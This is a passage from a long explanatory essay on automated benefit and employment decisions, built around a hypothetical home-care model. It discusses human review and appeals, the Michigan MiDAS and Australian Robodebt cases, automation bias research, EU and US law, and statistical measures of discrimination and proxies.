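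The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers don't meet. There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the wrong face had. Florida's letters are an example from government. The software applied the income limit, and a caseworker then picked a reason that was often false.

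The objection succeeds against anyone who would reject a model merely because its inner workings are hard to describe, but accept a nurse's word for why she cut someone's hours. It doesn't weaken the case for adequate notice. Neither a nurse's sincere account of her thinking nor a model's can show Mrs Hall that the cut was correct. A fact she can dispute would help her, such as a nurse's note that Mrs Hall "gets out of bed without help". The law should require such facts whether a nurse or a model makes the decision, and an agency that uses software has less excuse for not giving them, because it can store every calculation and run it again.

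## Providing human review, appeal and repair

Mrs Hall's letter lists the phone number of Dana Ortiz, a nurse who can change the decision about her care. Whether calling helps depends on choices the agency made earlier, such as how much time it gives Ortiz for each case and whether it lets her look beyond the questionnaire. The call also matters to other recipients, because their records may contain the same mistake as Mrs Hall's.

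### Choosing when and how to review

The agency first has to decide whether a nurse reviews a cut before or after it takes effect. Reviewing afterwards is cheaper, because the nurse sees only the cases that people dispute. But missed home care is harder to make up for than missed money. If Mrs Hall spends six weeks unable to get out of bed in the mornings, the agency can't undo that later.

The agency must then decide how many cuts to review. A random sample of 200 of the 2,000 cuts would contain about 30 wrong ones, which is enough to estimate the error rate but would leave about 270 other people with wrong cuts. The agency could instead review every cut of more than ten hours. It would probably catch more of the serious mistakes, but it would not learn how often the model is wrong overall.

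The reviewer should understand care and have no stake in the result, which rules out the vendor's staff and the manager whose budget benefits from the cuts. She also needs the power to overrule the model without asking permission. The Australian aged-care assessors lacked that power.

Finally, the agency must decide whether a recipient keeps her hours while she waits for a decision on her appeal. Continuing them gives people whose cuts are correct a reason to appeal just to gain time. Stopping them deprives people whose cuts are wrong of hours they should have, and the agency saves money by being slow. Continuing the hours gives the agency a financial reason to decide quickly, which is a good reason to prefer it where people depend on the service.

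### Why appeals leave most errors standing

Suppose that 5% of the 300 people with wrong cuts appeal, and all of them win. The agency corrects 15 cuts and 285 stand. Some of the people who didn't appeal may not have understood the letter, and others may have been too ill to argue or assumed that the computer was right. The agency's statistics would still look excellent because it would have reversed only 15 of 2,000 cuts, or 0.75%, although 15% of the cuts were wrong.

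Appeals are much better at revealing faults than at correcting them. Suppose one fault caused 100 of the wrong cuts, including Mrs Hall's: when an assessor left the question about getting out of bed blank, the software recorded that the person needed no help. If those 100 people appeal as often as everyone else, the chance that none of them is among the 15 is about one in 500. The agency will almost certainly have an example of the fault in its files, but will recognise it only if the person deciding the appeal asks how the wrong answer got there.

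When Ortiz restores Mrs Hall's hours, she should therefore record the cause. Someone with access to the model's records can then find every case where that question was left blank, including those of people who missed the deadline or never appealed. The agency should suspend the cuts in those cases while it checks them, restore hours to the people who need them, and repay what those people spent on replacement care.

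The table compares this search with other kinds of review. It assumes that a nurse notices two-thirds of the wrong cuts she examines.

| Type of review | Wrong cuts corrected | Wrong cuts left |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals alone | 15 | 285 |
| Appeals, then a search for the fault behind 100 cuts | About 110 | About 190 |
| A nurse checks a random 200 cuts | About 20 | About 280 |
| A nurse checks all 2,000 cuts | 200 | 100 |

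A search after an appeal won't find every fault. About 60% of the time, fifteen appeals would miss a fault that affected only ten people, and a fault that mainly affects people with dementia might never lead to an appeal. Random checks are useful mostly because they include people who don't complain.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's experience with its unemployment software, MiDAS, shows how few errors appeals can correct. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS compared claims with records from employers and government agencies. It automatically found fraud if someone reported no income for a week in a quarter when she had earned something. Suppose a woman earned $3,000 in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in March. Her wages come to about $231 a week when spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, so she appears to have been working while she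 claimed.

MiDAS then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire that didn't give the reason for suspecting her. Failing to return it or choosing certain answers led to a finding of fraud, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 appeals court decision available on FindLaw. The finding became final unless she protested within 30 days. The state could later garnish her wages or take her tax refund.

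Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported a rate of 93% from a review of the first 22,427 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fullest count, covering 62,784 unappealed cases. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

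Only 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, about 7% of the total. If the agency had relied on appeals, the 44,000 findings would have stood. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money she wasn't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Reversing the finding removed the accusation and its penalties but did not always cancel the debt.

The investigators seem to have halved the error rate, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and theirs may have been stronger. More worryingly, 44% of the findings they handled were reversed on review. An interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain why. In 72% of the reversals it describes, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. Staff who checked the arithmetic but accepted the averaging would have repeated the computer's mistake. In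 another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned new information.

Some officials saw problems but could do little about them. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a policy official testified that he had advised against the software's rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The head of the collections unit had no power to stop a collection. Her staff told callers who questioned the fraud finding itself to hang up and call customer service. The agency's director switched off the automated findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

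### Who paid for the mistakes

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue, but only for people whose money the state first collected on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their due process rights if state law gave them no other adequate remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that this was the first such ruling in Michigan.

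The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the settlement covered about 3,200 people, or roughly 8% of the 40,000 the state had wrongly accused. Their lawyer said that each would recover more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would receive additional money. The first payments came more than ten years after the state began using MiDAS to accuse people.

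Michigan taxpayers paid for the settlement. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) notes that the legislature had set aside the $20 million. The agency's own review had earlier led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. Because that review also reached people who had never sued, it repaired more cases than the lawsuit did, and it did so years earlier.

Another group of claimants, led by Patti Jo Cahoo, tried to make the vendors pay as well, using Section 1983, a federal statute that allows suits against anyone who uses state authority to cause a violation of constitutional rights. CSG Government Solutions had managed the project and helped write the requirements for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". It had also recommended spreading a claimant's earnings over time when neither she nor her employer supplied better figures.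 FAST Enterprises had configured the software and promised that it would comply with the law.

FAST argued that a computer system isn't a "person" who can be sued. An appeals court had already answered in 2019 that "MiDAS did not create itself." In 2021 the district court ruled that a jury could hold both companies responsible, even though the state made the final decisions, because the harm was a foreseeable result of their work. It also rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, since Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

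That ruling let the claims go forward without finding either company liable. The lawsuit had also shrunk. The district court refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, and in June 2023 the appeals court found the last two officials immune. It did so because the four remaining claimants had received notices months or years before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly showed that such early notice was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate, and the claims against the two vendors were still pending.

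An agency buying software can avoid some of this uncertainty by assigning responsibility in the contract. The home-care agency could require the vendor to preserve its records, help search for shared faults and pay for those it caused. The vendor would probably charge more in return. The agency should still compensate recipients first and then recover the money from the vendor, so that Mrs Hall does not have to wait while the two organisations argue about who was at fault.

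During the pandemic, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ordered workers to repay benefits before it had determined whether they had protested or appealed in time, according to its *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). A $55 million settlement covering more than 23,000 workers received final approval in May 2025, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). The dispute was about when the state could start collecting, so finding overpayments more accurately would not have prevented it.

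### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made the averaging mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 it took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. If the figures differed, people had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people.

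Some people appealed against their welfare debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging a person's income could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal against these rulings or apply them to other cases, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each successful appeal helped one person while the department went on using the same method against everyone else. The government conceded that the method was unlawful only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court.

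In 2020 the government began refunding the money and agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. A Royal Commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and its evidence helped the claimants seek more compensation. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, with the public bearing the cost, as in Michigan.

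In October 2024 Australia replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which has a panel for cases that raise wider issues. A separate council can look for systemic problems. These reforms address the failure to learn from appeals, but the Ombudsman's 2026 findings on aged care show that they have not ensured that officials can correct a result before anyone appeals.

### How well people check machines

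A human reviewer won't necessarily notice a mistake, partly because of automation bias. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

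Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In another 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI help or used an unbiased version. When the AI favoured one race, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

Officials may rarely overrule a system even when they can. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that job counsellors changed the result in fewer than one case in 100. A low rate could mean the software was usually right, so an overseer would need to have someone independently assess a sample of cases before drawing a conclusion.

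Overruling an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied US bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the rest did better. But Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. It probably helped that the staff could see other information about the family.

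People and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, according to a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI on their own. In a field trial that Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025, chance determined whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score before making a bail decision. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but following the score alone would have produced worse ones.

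The In-Mind overview *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. The doctors would probably struggle to tell which of the AI's answers to reject. The overview also warns that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, even if that person can't explain or change the result. A poor reviewer may therefore leave patients worse informed about the risk than no reviewer would.

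These findings are another reason for Ortiz to telephone Mrs Hall instead of rereading the questionnaire, since most of the experiments measured how well people judge a machine's answer from the information already in front of them. The agency could also plant a few errors among the files to see whether its nurses catch them.

### When human involvement counts in law

The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions cover only those that are solely automated, which gives companies a reason to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European regulators have long held that token approval is not enough to avoid the restrictions, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

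The SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) closed another loophole in the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a bank a score for someone who was then refused a loan. It argued that the bank had made the decision, while SCHUFA had only supplied a number. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the bureau would owe the applicant nothing even though it could explain the score, and the bank often couldn't explain it.

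Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In most cases the person must also be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. If the home-care programme were in Europe, its vendor might have these duties directly, because the agency follows the model's prediction in every case. The judgment doesn't specify how much weight a lender can give a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

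Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard a result or stop the system. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. But Article 14 sets no test for whether oversight works, and it gives Mrs Hall no right to appeal. In-Mind's overview calls Article 14's approach "at best, empirically naïve", given how poorly people detect errors.

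California has chosen a narrower rule for workplaces. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, HR Dive reported, but signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), which takes effect on 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employee must receive a notice and can ask for a description of her own data.

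The weakness is that a reviewer may corroborate the software's result with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse worker's broken scanner records long breaks she didn't take, and the software recommends dismissing her. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find the same breaks. An earlier draft of the bill, shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), required an independent investigation, which might have led someone to examine the scanner. The legislature removed that requirement, along with provisions that let workers sue for damages and that covered independent contractors.

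Once someone shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the law requires the employer to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps enforcement because the employer has the records and is much better placed than the employee to prove what happened. But the penalty is only $500 per violation, and although the notice must name someone who can give more information, the law doesn't require that person to be able to reverse the dismissal.

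### Designing for challenge and watching the reviewers

It is often too late to add an appeal process once a system is finished, because the software may not have kept the information an appeal requires. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend contestability by design, which means planning how people will challenge a system while still deciding whether to use it. If decisions can harm people, designers should choose a technique that those people or their representatives can understand.

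Landau and colleagues want agencies to test how people can challenge decisions, using real cases before launch, without leaving anyone in the trial worse off than under the old system. The home-care agency could send trial letters containing a known mistake and count how many recipients find it, reach Ortiz and get it corrected. If few do, the agency still has time to improve the letter or the phone line. Landau and colleagues also want every system to have an "off-ramp", a practical way to stop using it if people can't challenge it adequately. For the home-care agency, this means keeping enough trained nurses to take over, which costs money even if it never needs them.

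They suggest tracking how many people challenge a system, since a high number may reveal flaws. A low number is harder to interpret. If only 5% of people affected by incorrect cuts appeal, the agency could wrongly assume that the rest are satisfied.

Reviewers can be careless or have poor incentives, so someone has to oversee them too. The legal scholar Johann Laux borrows from democratic theory the idea that people can reasonably trust an institution when its rules do not take its officials' good conduct for granted. Laux draws six principles from this idea, which the home-care agency could apply as follows.

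| Laux's principle | A possible use in the home-care programme |
|---|---|
| Justification | Ortiz records why she upheld or reversed each cut |
| Periodical mandates | Her appointment as a reviewer ends after a fixed term, and the agency checks her work before renewing it |
| Collective decisions | Two nurses decide the hardest cases together |
| Limited competence of institutions | The office that reviews cuts doesn't also manage the budget or the vendor's contract |
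| Justiciability and accountability | A recipient can take Ortiz's decision to a tribunal, and Ortiz answers for how she reached it |
| Transparency | The agency publishes how often each kind of review changes the result |

These principles guard against incompetence and bad incentives, but every extra layer of review takes time. Two nurses who share automation bias may also make the same mistake. The agency could use pairs of nurses only for large cuts, and have the second nurse decide before seeing the first nurse's answer.

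### When review slows help or adds bias

Human review can harm the people it is meant to protect. If a nurse had to approve every result, someone leaving hospital might wait weeks for an aide the model could have approved in a minute. Reviewers can also introduce errors into accurate or fair results. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score for criminal defendants predicted less accurately than the score alone, and the score influenced their predictions differently for black and white defendants.

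The agency can avoid most of the delay by letting the model approve or increase care immediately and requiring review only before a refusal or a cut. Some people will receive more hours than they should until a later check, but nobody will go without an aide because a nurse is busy. The agency can also allow Ortiz to restore hours but not reduce them further. Her mistakes may then cost the state money, but they can't leave a recipient with less care than the model assigned.

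Bias is harder to remove. Suppose the nurses correct 90 of the 100 wrong cuts in group A but only 110 of the 200 in group B, perhaps because they telephone during the day, when more people in group B have nobody at home to help them answer. Wrong cuts fall from 300 to 100, and both groups are better off. But someone in group B was three times as likely as someone in group A to have a wrong cut before the review, and is more than 13 times as likely after it. Abandoning the review would take care away from 200 people who need it. The agency should keep it, record the results for each group, and start telephoning in the evenings.

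## Testing for unequal treatment

Even after nurses review the home-care model's cuts, people in group B can be many times as likely as people in group A to have their care wrongly cut. Someone in group B might reasonably call that discrimination. Whether a US court would agree depends on who made the decision, why, and which law she sues under, and may depend less on the size of the gap than she expects.

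### Two routes to an equal protection claim

The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, so she could use it against the home-care agency but usually not against a private insurer that used the same model. She could show either that the agency classified people by race, for instance by setting different thresholds for black and white recipients, or that it had a discriminatory purpose in adopting a rule that doesn't mention race. Either would normally lead to strict scrutiny, under which the agency must show that it needed to use race for a compelling interest and did so as narrowly as possible. Courts are less strict about sex, and far less strict about age or disability.

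In the 1970s, black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, failed a test of verbal skills about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that this gap did not make the test unconstitutional, because nobody had shown a discriminatory purpose. Three years later, the Court explained what it meant by purpose in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, and almost all its veterans were men. Legislators must have known that this would keep women out of many jobs, but the Court upheld the law, finding that they had passed it in spite of that effect, not because of it.

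Courts usually have to infer purpose from the circumstances. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) lists the circumstances that courts consider, including the history behind a decision, departures from normal procedure and the administrative record. Emails would be strong evidence if they showed that the home-care agency picked the harsher of two thresholds because the extra cuts would fall on group B, whose members seldom appeal. A spreadsheet showing only that the agency had foreseen the gap would be much weaker evidence.

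Claims of discriminatory intent or racial classification can easily fail when a model never receives anyone's race. *Beyond Intent*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, points out that software has no intentions, that an official who relies on a score did not choose the weights behind it, and that the designers of a complex system may be unable to explain those weights. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) adds that the Supreme Court defines racial classification narrowly. In *Hernandez v. New York*, for example, a plurality of the justices called a prosecutor's reason for rejecting jurors race-neutral even though it might exclude a disproportionate number of Latinos.

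These points make purpose hard, but not impossible, to prove. People still choose a model's target, data and threshold. Someone who adds postcodes to exclude black applicants intends to discriminate, even if software carries out the exclusion.

### Disparate impact under statute

Congress can forbid more than the Constitution does. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work well, and both excluded black workers disproportionately. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII could forbid such requirements even without discriminatory intent. Congress wrote this doctrine, called disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. A case now has three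 steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose hiring software rejects everyone who lives more than ten miles away, and this excludes a larger share of group B than of other groups. The employer might show that people who live further away are late more often. A rejected applicant could answer, without having to prove what the employer intended, that asking about reliable transport predicts lateness equally well and excludes fewer people in group B.

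In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims, if the person suing can trace the disparity to a specific policy. Home care comes under a different part of the 1964 Act, Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Its text forbids only intentional discrimination based on race, colour or national origin, although federal agencies wrote regulations that also covered unintentional disparate impact. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), only the government can enforce those regulations. A home-care recipient could complain to a federal agency about disparate impact but couldn't sue over it under Title VI.

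### What the home-care figures show

The overseer can compare groups A and B in several ways.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who keep their hours | 85% | 72.5% | B's rate is 0.85 times A's |
| People whose hours the model cuts | 15% | 27.5% | B's rate is 1.83 times A's |
| Cuts that are wrong | 11.1% | 18.2% | B's rate is 1.64 times A's |
| People who suffer a wrong cut | 1.7% | 5% | B's rate is 3 times A's |

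The ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule of thumb, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 in guidelines on hiring tests. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Passing should not reassure the overseer much, because the ratio changes little when most people get the good outcome. A model that cut care hours for 1% of group A and 20% of group B would also pass, with a ratio of 0.81, although people in group B would be 20 times as likely to lose hours.

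Since losing hours is the harm here, the ratio of 1.83 is more informative. But a ratio can make a small difference look large when a harm is very rare. If the model cut care for one person in 1,000 in group A and two in 1,000 in group B, the ratio would be 2, but the difference would be one person in 1,000. An overseer should therefore publish the rates along with any ratio.

A significance test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. If the model had cut hours at random for 20% of everyone, the two groups' rates would still have differed slightly. The standard error measures the typical size of such a difference, and for groups of 6,000 and 4,000 people it is

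√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

The actual difference of 12.5 points is about 15 standard errors. In a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court said that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that chance was responsible. The test doesn't show what caused the gap or how much it matters. With 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, the same percentages would differ by only about 1.5 standard errors, but each person who lost care would be just as badly off.

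The wrong cuts are more direct evidence of a fault in the model, but correcting them all would leave most of the gap. The model correctly cuts hours for 800 people in group A (13.3%) and 900 in group B (22.5%), which accounts for 9.2 of the 12.5 percentage points between the groups. More people in group B may have recovered, or the programme's rules may leave out needs that are more common among them. An error count can't distinguish these explanations, because a cut counts as correct if it follows the rules.

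All these figures describe effects. They don't show that the agency classified anyone by race or chose the model to harm group B, so under *Davis* even a difference of 15 standard errors would not prove a constitutional violation. They don't prove that the model is lawful either. Where a statute allows a disparate impact claim, they could be enough for its first step, and they could also support other evidence of purpose.

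### Why a model can't satisfy every measure of fairness

Journalists at ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS reached opposite conclusions from much the same data. *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (Huq, 2019) reports that ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of roughly 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants high risk. The company replied that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

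The home-care model does worse for group B on both kinds of measure. If everyone who kept their hours was entitled to them, the model wrongly cut the hours of 1.9% of the 5,200 people in group A who should have kept them, and 6.5% of the 3,100 in group B. Cuts are also less reliable in group B, where 18.2% are wrong.

The agency could not easily equalise both rates. Suppose it adjusted the model so that 15% of cuts were wrong in each group, without changing the number of correct cuts. There would be about 141 wrong cuts in group A and 159 in group B, still 300 in all. But among people who should have kept their hours, 5.1% of group B would lose some, compared with 2.7% of group A. The conflict arises because the programme's rules justify cuts for a larger share of group B. It would disappear only if the model made no mistakes or if cuts were justified for the same share of each group.

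Someone therefore has to choose which inequality matters more, and a statistician has no special authority to do so. A recipient who needs her hours probably cares most about her chance of losing them wrongly. The agency may care more about how likely a given cut is to be correct. Huq proposes judging criminal justice algorithms by the net burden they place on a racial minority over time. This test is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to apply before a system has been running for years.

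### Proxies, and why leaving out race isn't enough

A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected trait without naming it. In an example from Banks and colleagues, a lender's model doesn't use race, but it learns that people who shop at certain stores or live in certain districts default more often. Because of residential segregation and unequal wealth, those facts also reveal something about race, so an accurate model can still reject black applicants more often.

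The usual remedy is to drop suspicious inputs. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, examined eight tools that US police, courts and parole boards commonly use. All eight leave out race, six leave out education and four leave out employment, but all eight use criminal history. Yang and Dobbie consider this approach haphazard, since criminal history is almost certainly correlated with race too. Removing every correlated input might leave designers with no inputs to use for prediction.

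Dropping race from a model can even give its proxies more weight. Yang and Dobbie imagine 100 defendants, half black and half white. Eight in ten of the black defendants have a criminal record, compared with three in ten of the white ones. When a model uses both race and criminal record to predict whether someone will miss a court date, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being black adds 33.0. When the model can't use race, a record adds 70.7 points. The additional 16.6 points are a proxy effect. Most people with records are black, so the weight on a record now includes some of the weight that was on race.

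Yang and Dobbie's correction includes race while the model learns its weights, then gives everyone the same value for race when it makes predictions:

prediction = b₀ + b₁U + b₂C + b₃P̄

U stands for the inputs unrelated to race and C for those correlated with it. P̄ is the population average of the race variable, which is 0.5 here because half the defendants are black. Each b is a coefficient the model learned with race included. Whatever their race, defendants without a record get 3.8 + (33.0 × 0.5), or 20.3%, and those with a record get 74.4%.

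| Model | Average predicted risk, white defendants | Average predicted risk, black defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| Leaves out race | 32% | 67% | 35 |
| Uses the correction | 37% | 64% | 27 |

The correction removes less than a quarter of the gap left after dropping race. The rest exists because a larger share of black defendants than white defendants have records. If police had recorded black people's offences more often than white people's, the correction would not remove that bias. Yang and Dobbie also propose learning the weights from white defendants alone and applying them to everyone. On data from New York City, both methods substantially reduced the number of black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

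In home care, the correction would work well against one kind of past bias. Suppose nurses used to award people in group B two hours fewer than people in group A who gave the same answers. A model that knew each person's group would learn to subtract two hours for group B. Since group B is 40% of recipients, the corrected model would subtract 0.8 hours from everyone instead. Total hours would stay the same and the unequal treatment would disappear. But if the nurses had also recorded group B's needs as milder than they were, the answers would be biased too, and the correction would not remove that bias.

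### Choosing a different model

An agency can often find several models that are about equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas called this "model multiplicity" in 2022. Suppose the home-care vendor has a second model that also makes 300 wrong cuts, 170 in group A and 130 in group B. They would affect 2.8% of group A and 3.3% of group B, a much smaller gap than the first model's 1.7% and 5%. But 70 more people in group A would lose care they need, and one of them could reasonably ask why the agency chose this model.

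It is better to look for a fault the agency can correct for everyone. In the last section's example, a blank answer about getting out of bed caused 100 of the wrong cuts. If 75 of those were in group B, fixing the fault would reduce wrong cuts from 200 to 125 in group B and from 100 to 75 in group A. Nobody would be worse off, and the agency would not have classified anyone by group.

Sometimes a model treats groups unequally because of its target, the quantity it is built to predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. Correcting the disparity would have raised the black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers had to compare patients by race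 to find the fault, but a model can predict health instead of cost without using anyone's race. The home-care model's target, past awards, is worth checking in the same way.

These examples also explain why people disagree about whether fairness reduces accuracy. If groups really differ in the outcome, making results more equal may mean more mistakes, but if the target is wrong or the data are faulty, fixing the problem may improve both fairness and accuracy. Banks and colleagues expect the trade-off to become more common as models get more accurate, though they cite public policy research that found it can be negligible.

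### Who decides what counts as a proxy

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that statistics can't settle which inputs are proxies, because the answer requires a political judgement. The article starts with Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India who had served in the US military. In the 1920s, judges used Thind's caste, ancestry and birthplace to decide whether he was white and could therefore become a citizen, so these facts helped determine his race and did not merely correlate with it.

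The article notes that modern courts are inconsistent too. They have treated geography and ancestry as proxies for race, but not some hairstyles that people strongly associate with it. Programmers now make similar choices with less scrutiny. The article objects that methods like Yang and Dobbie's assume race can be separated from the features people have historically used to assign it. It also criticises tests of a model's results, because someone must still decide how large a difference counts as discrimination.

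The home-care questionnaire could raise this problem if the vendor added a question about living with relatives, which people in group B do more often. Relatives at home may reduce someone's need for a paid aide. But they may also be at work all day, and live with her because none of them can afford to move out. The answers could have the same correlation of 0.4 with group membership in both cases, so the correlation can't distinguish between them. Whether the programme should rely on unpaid relatives at all is a question for the legislature or a public rule, not for the vendor's programmer.

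The critique is persuasive about who should choose, but the calculations are still useful. The legislature could decide more sensibly if it knew that the question would take an average of two hours a week from group B and half an hour from group A. Yang and Dobbie avoid some of the arbitrary choices by treating every correlated input the same way, although that is itself a judgement about what fairness requires.

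Some harmed groups have no name. Banks and colleagues quote a warning from Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that algorithms can create new categories from facts such as someone's web browser or apartment number. If the home-care model did badly for everyone who answered by telephone, a comparison of groups A and B might miss the problem, and discrimination law might not protect those people. The overseer can still look for such patterns by checking where the errors cluster.

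### How US law changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In December the Department of Justice (2025) issued a rule removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, which had barred recipients of its funding from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Hartz and colleagues note that the department skipped the usual public comment period, using an exception for matters such as grants and benefits. The Department of Transportation (2026) published a parallel rule in June 2026.

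The home-care programme would get its federal money from the health department, which has its own Title VI regulations. The executive order directs the Attorney General to begin repealing or amending such regulations at every agency, so the overseer would need to check which version was in force.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais*. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-black congressional district after lower courts found that a map with only one probably violated the Voting Rights Act by weakening black votes. Other voters challenged the new map and won. The Court held that the relevant section of the Act imposes liability only when circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan, dissenting, said that the majority was turning the test of effects that Congress chose in 1982 into a test of purpose. Five weeks later, an unsigned order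 applying *Callais* referred to "our colorblind Constitution".

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, soon extended this reasoning to employment. On 9 June, its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declared that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. These include the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. Three days later, the office's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) concluded that the main federal law on credit discrimination forbids only intentional discrimination.

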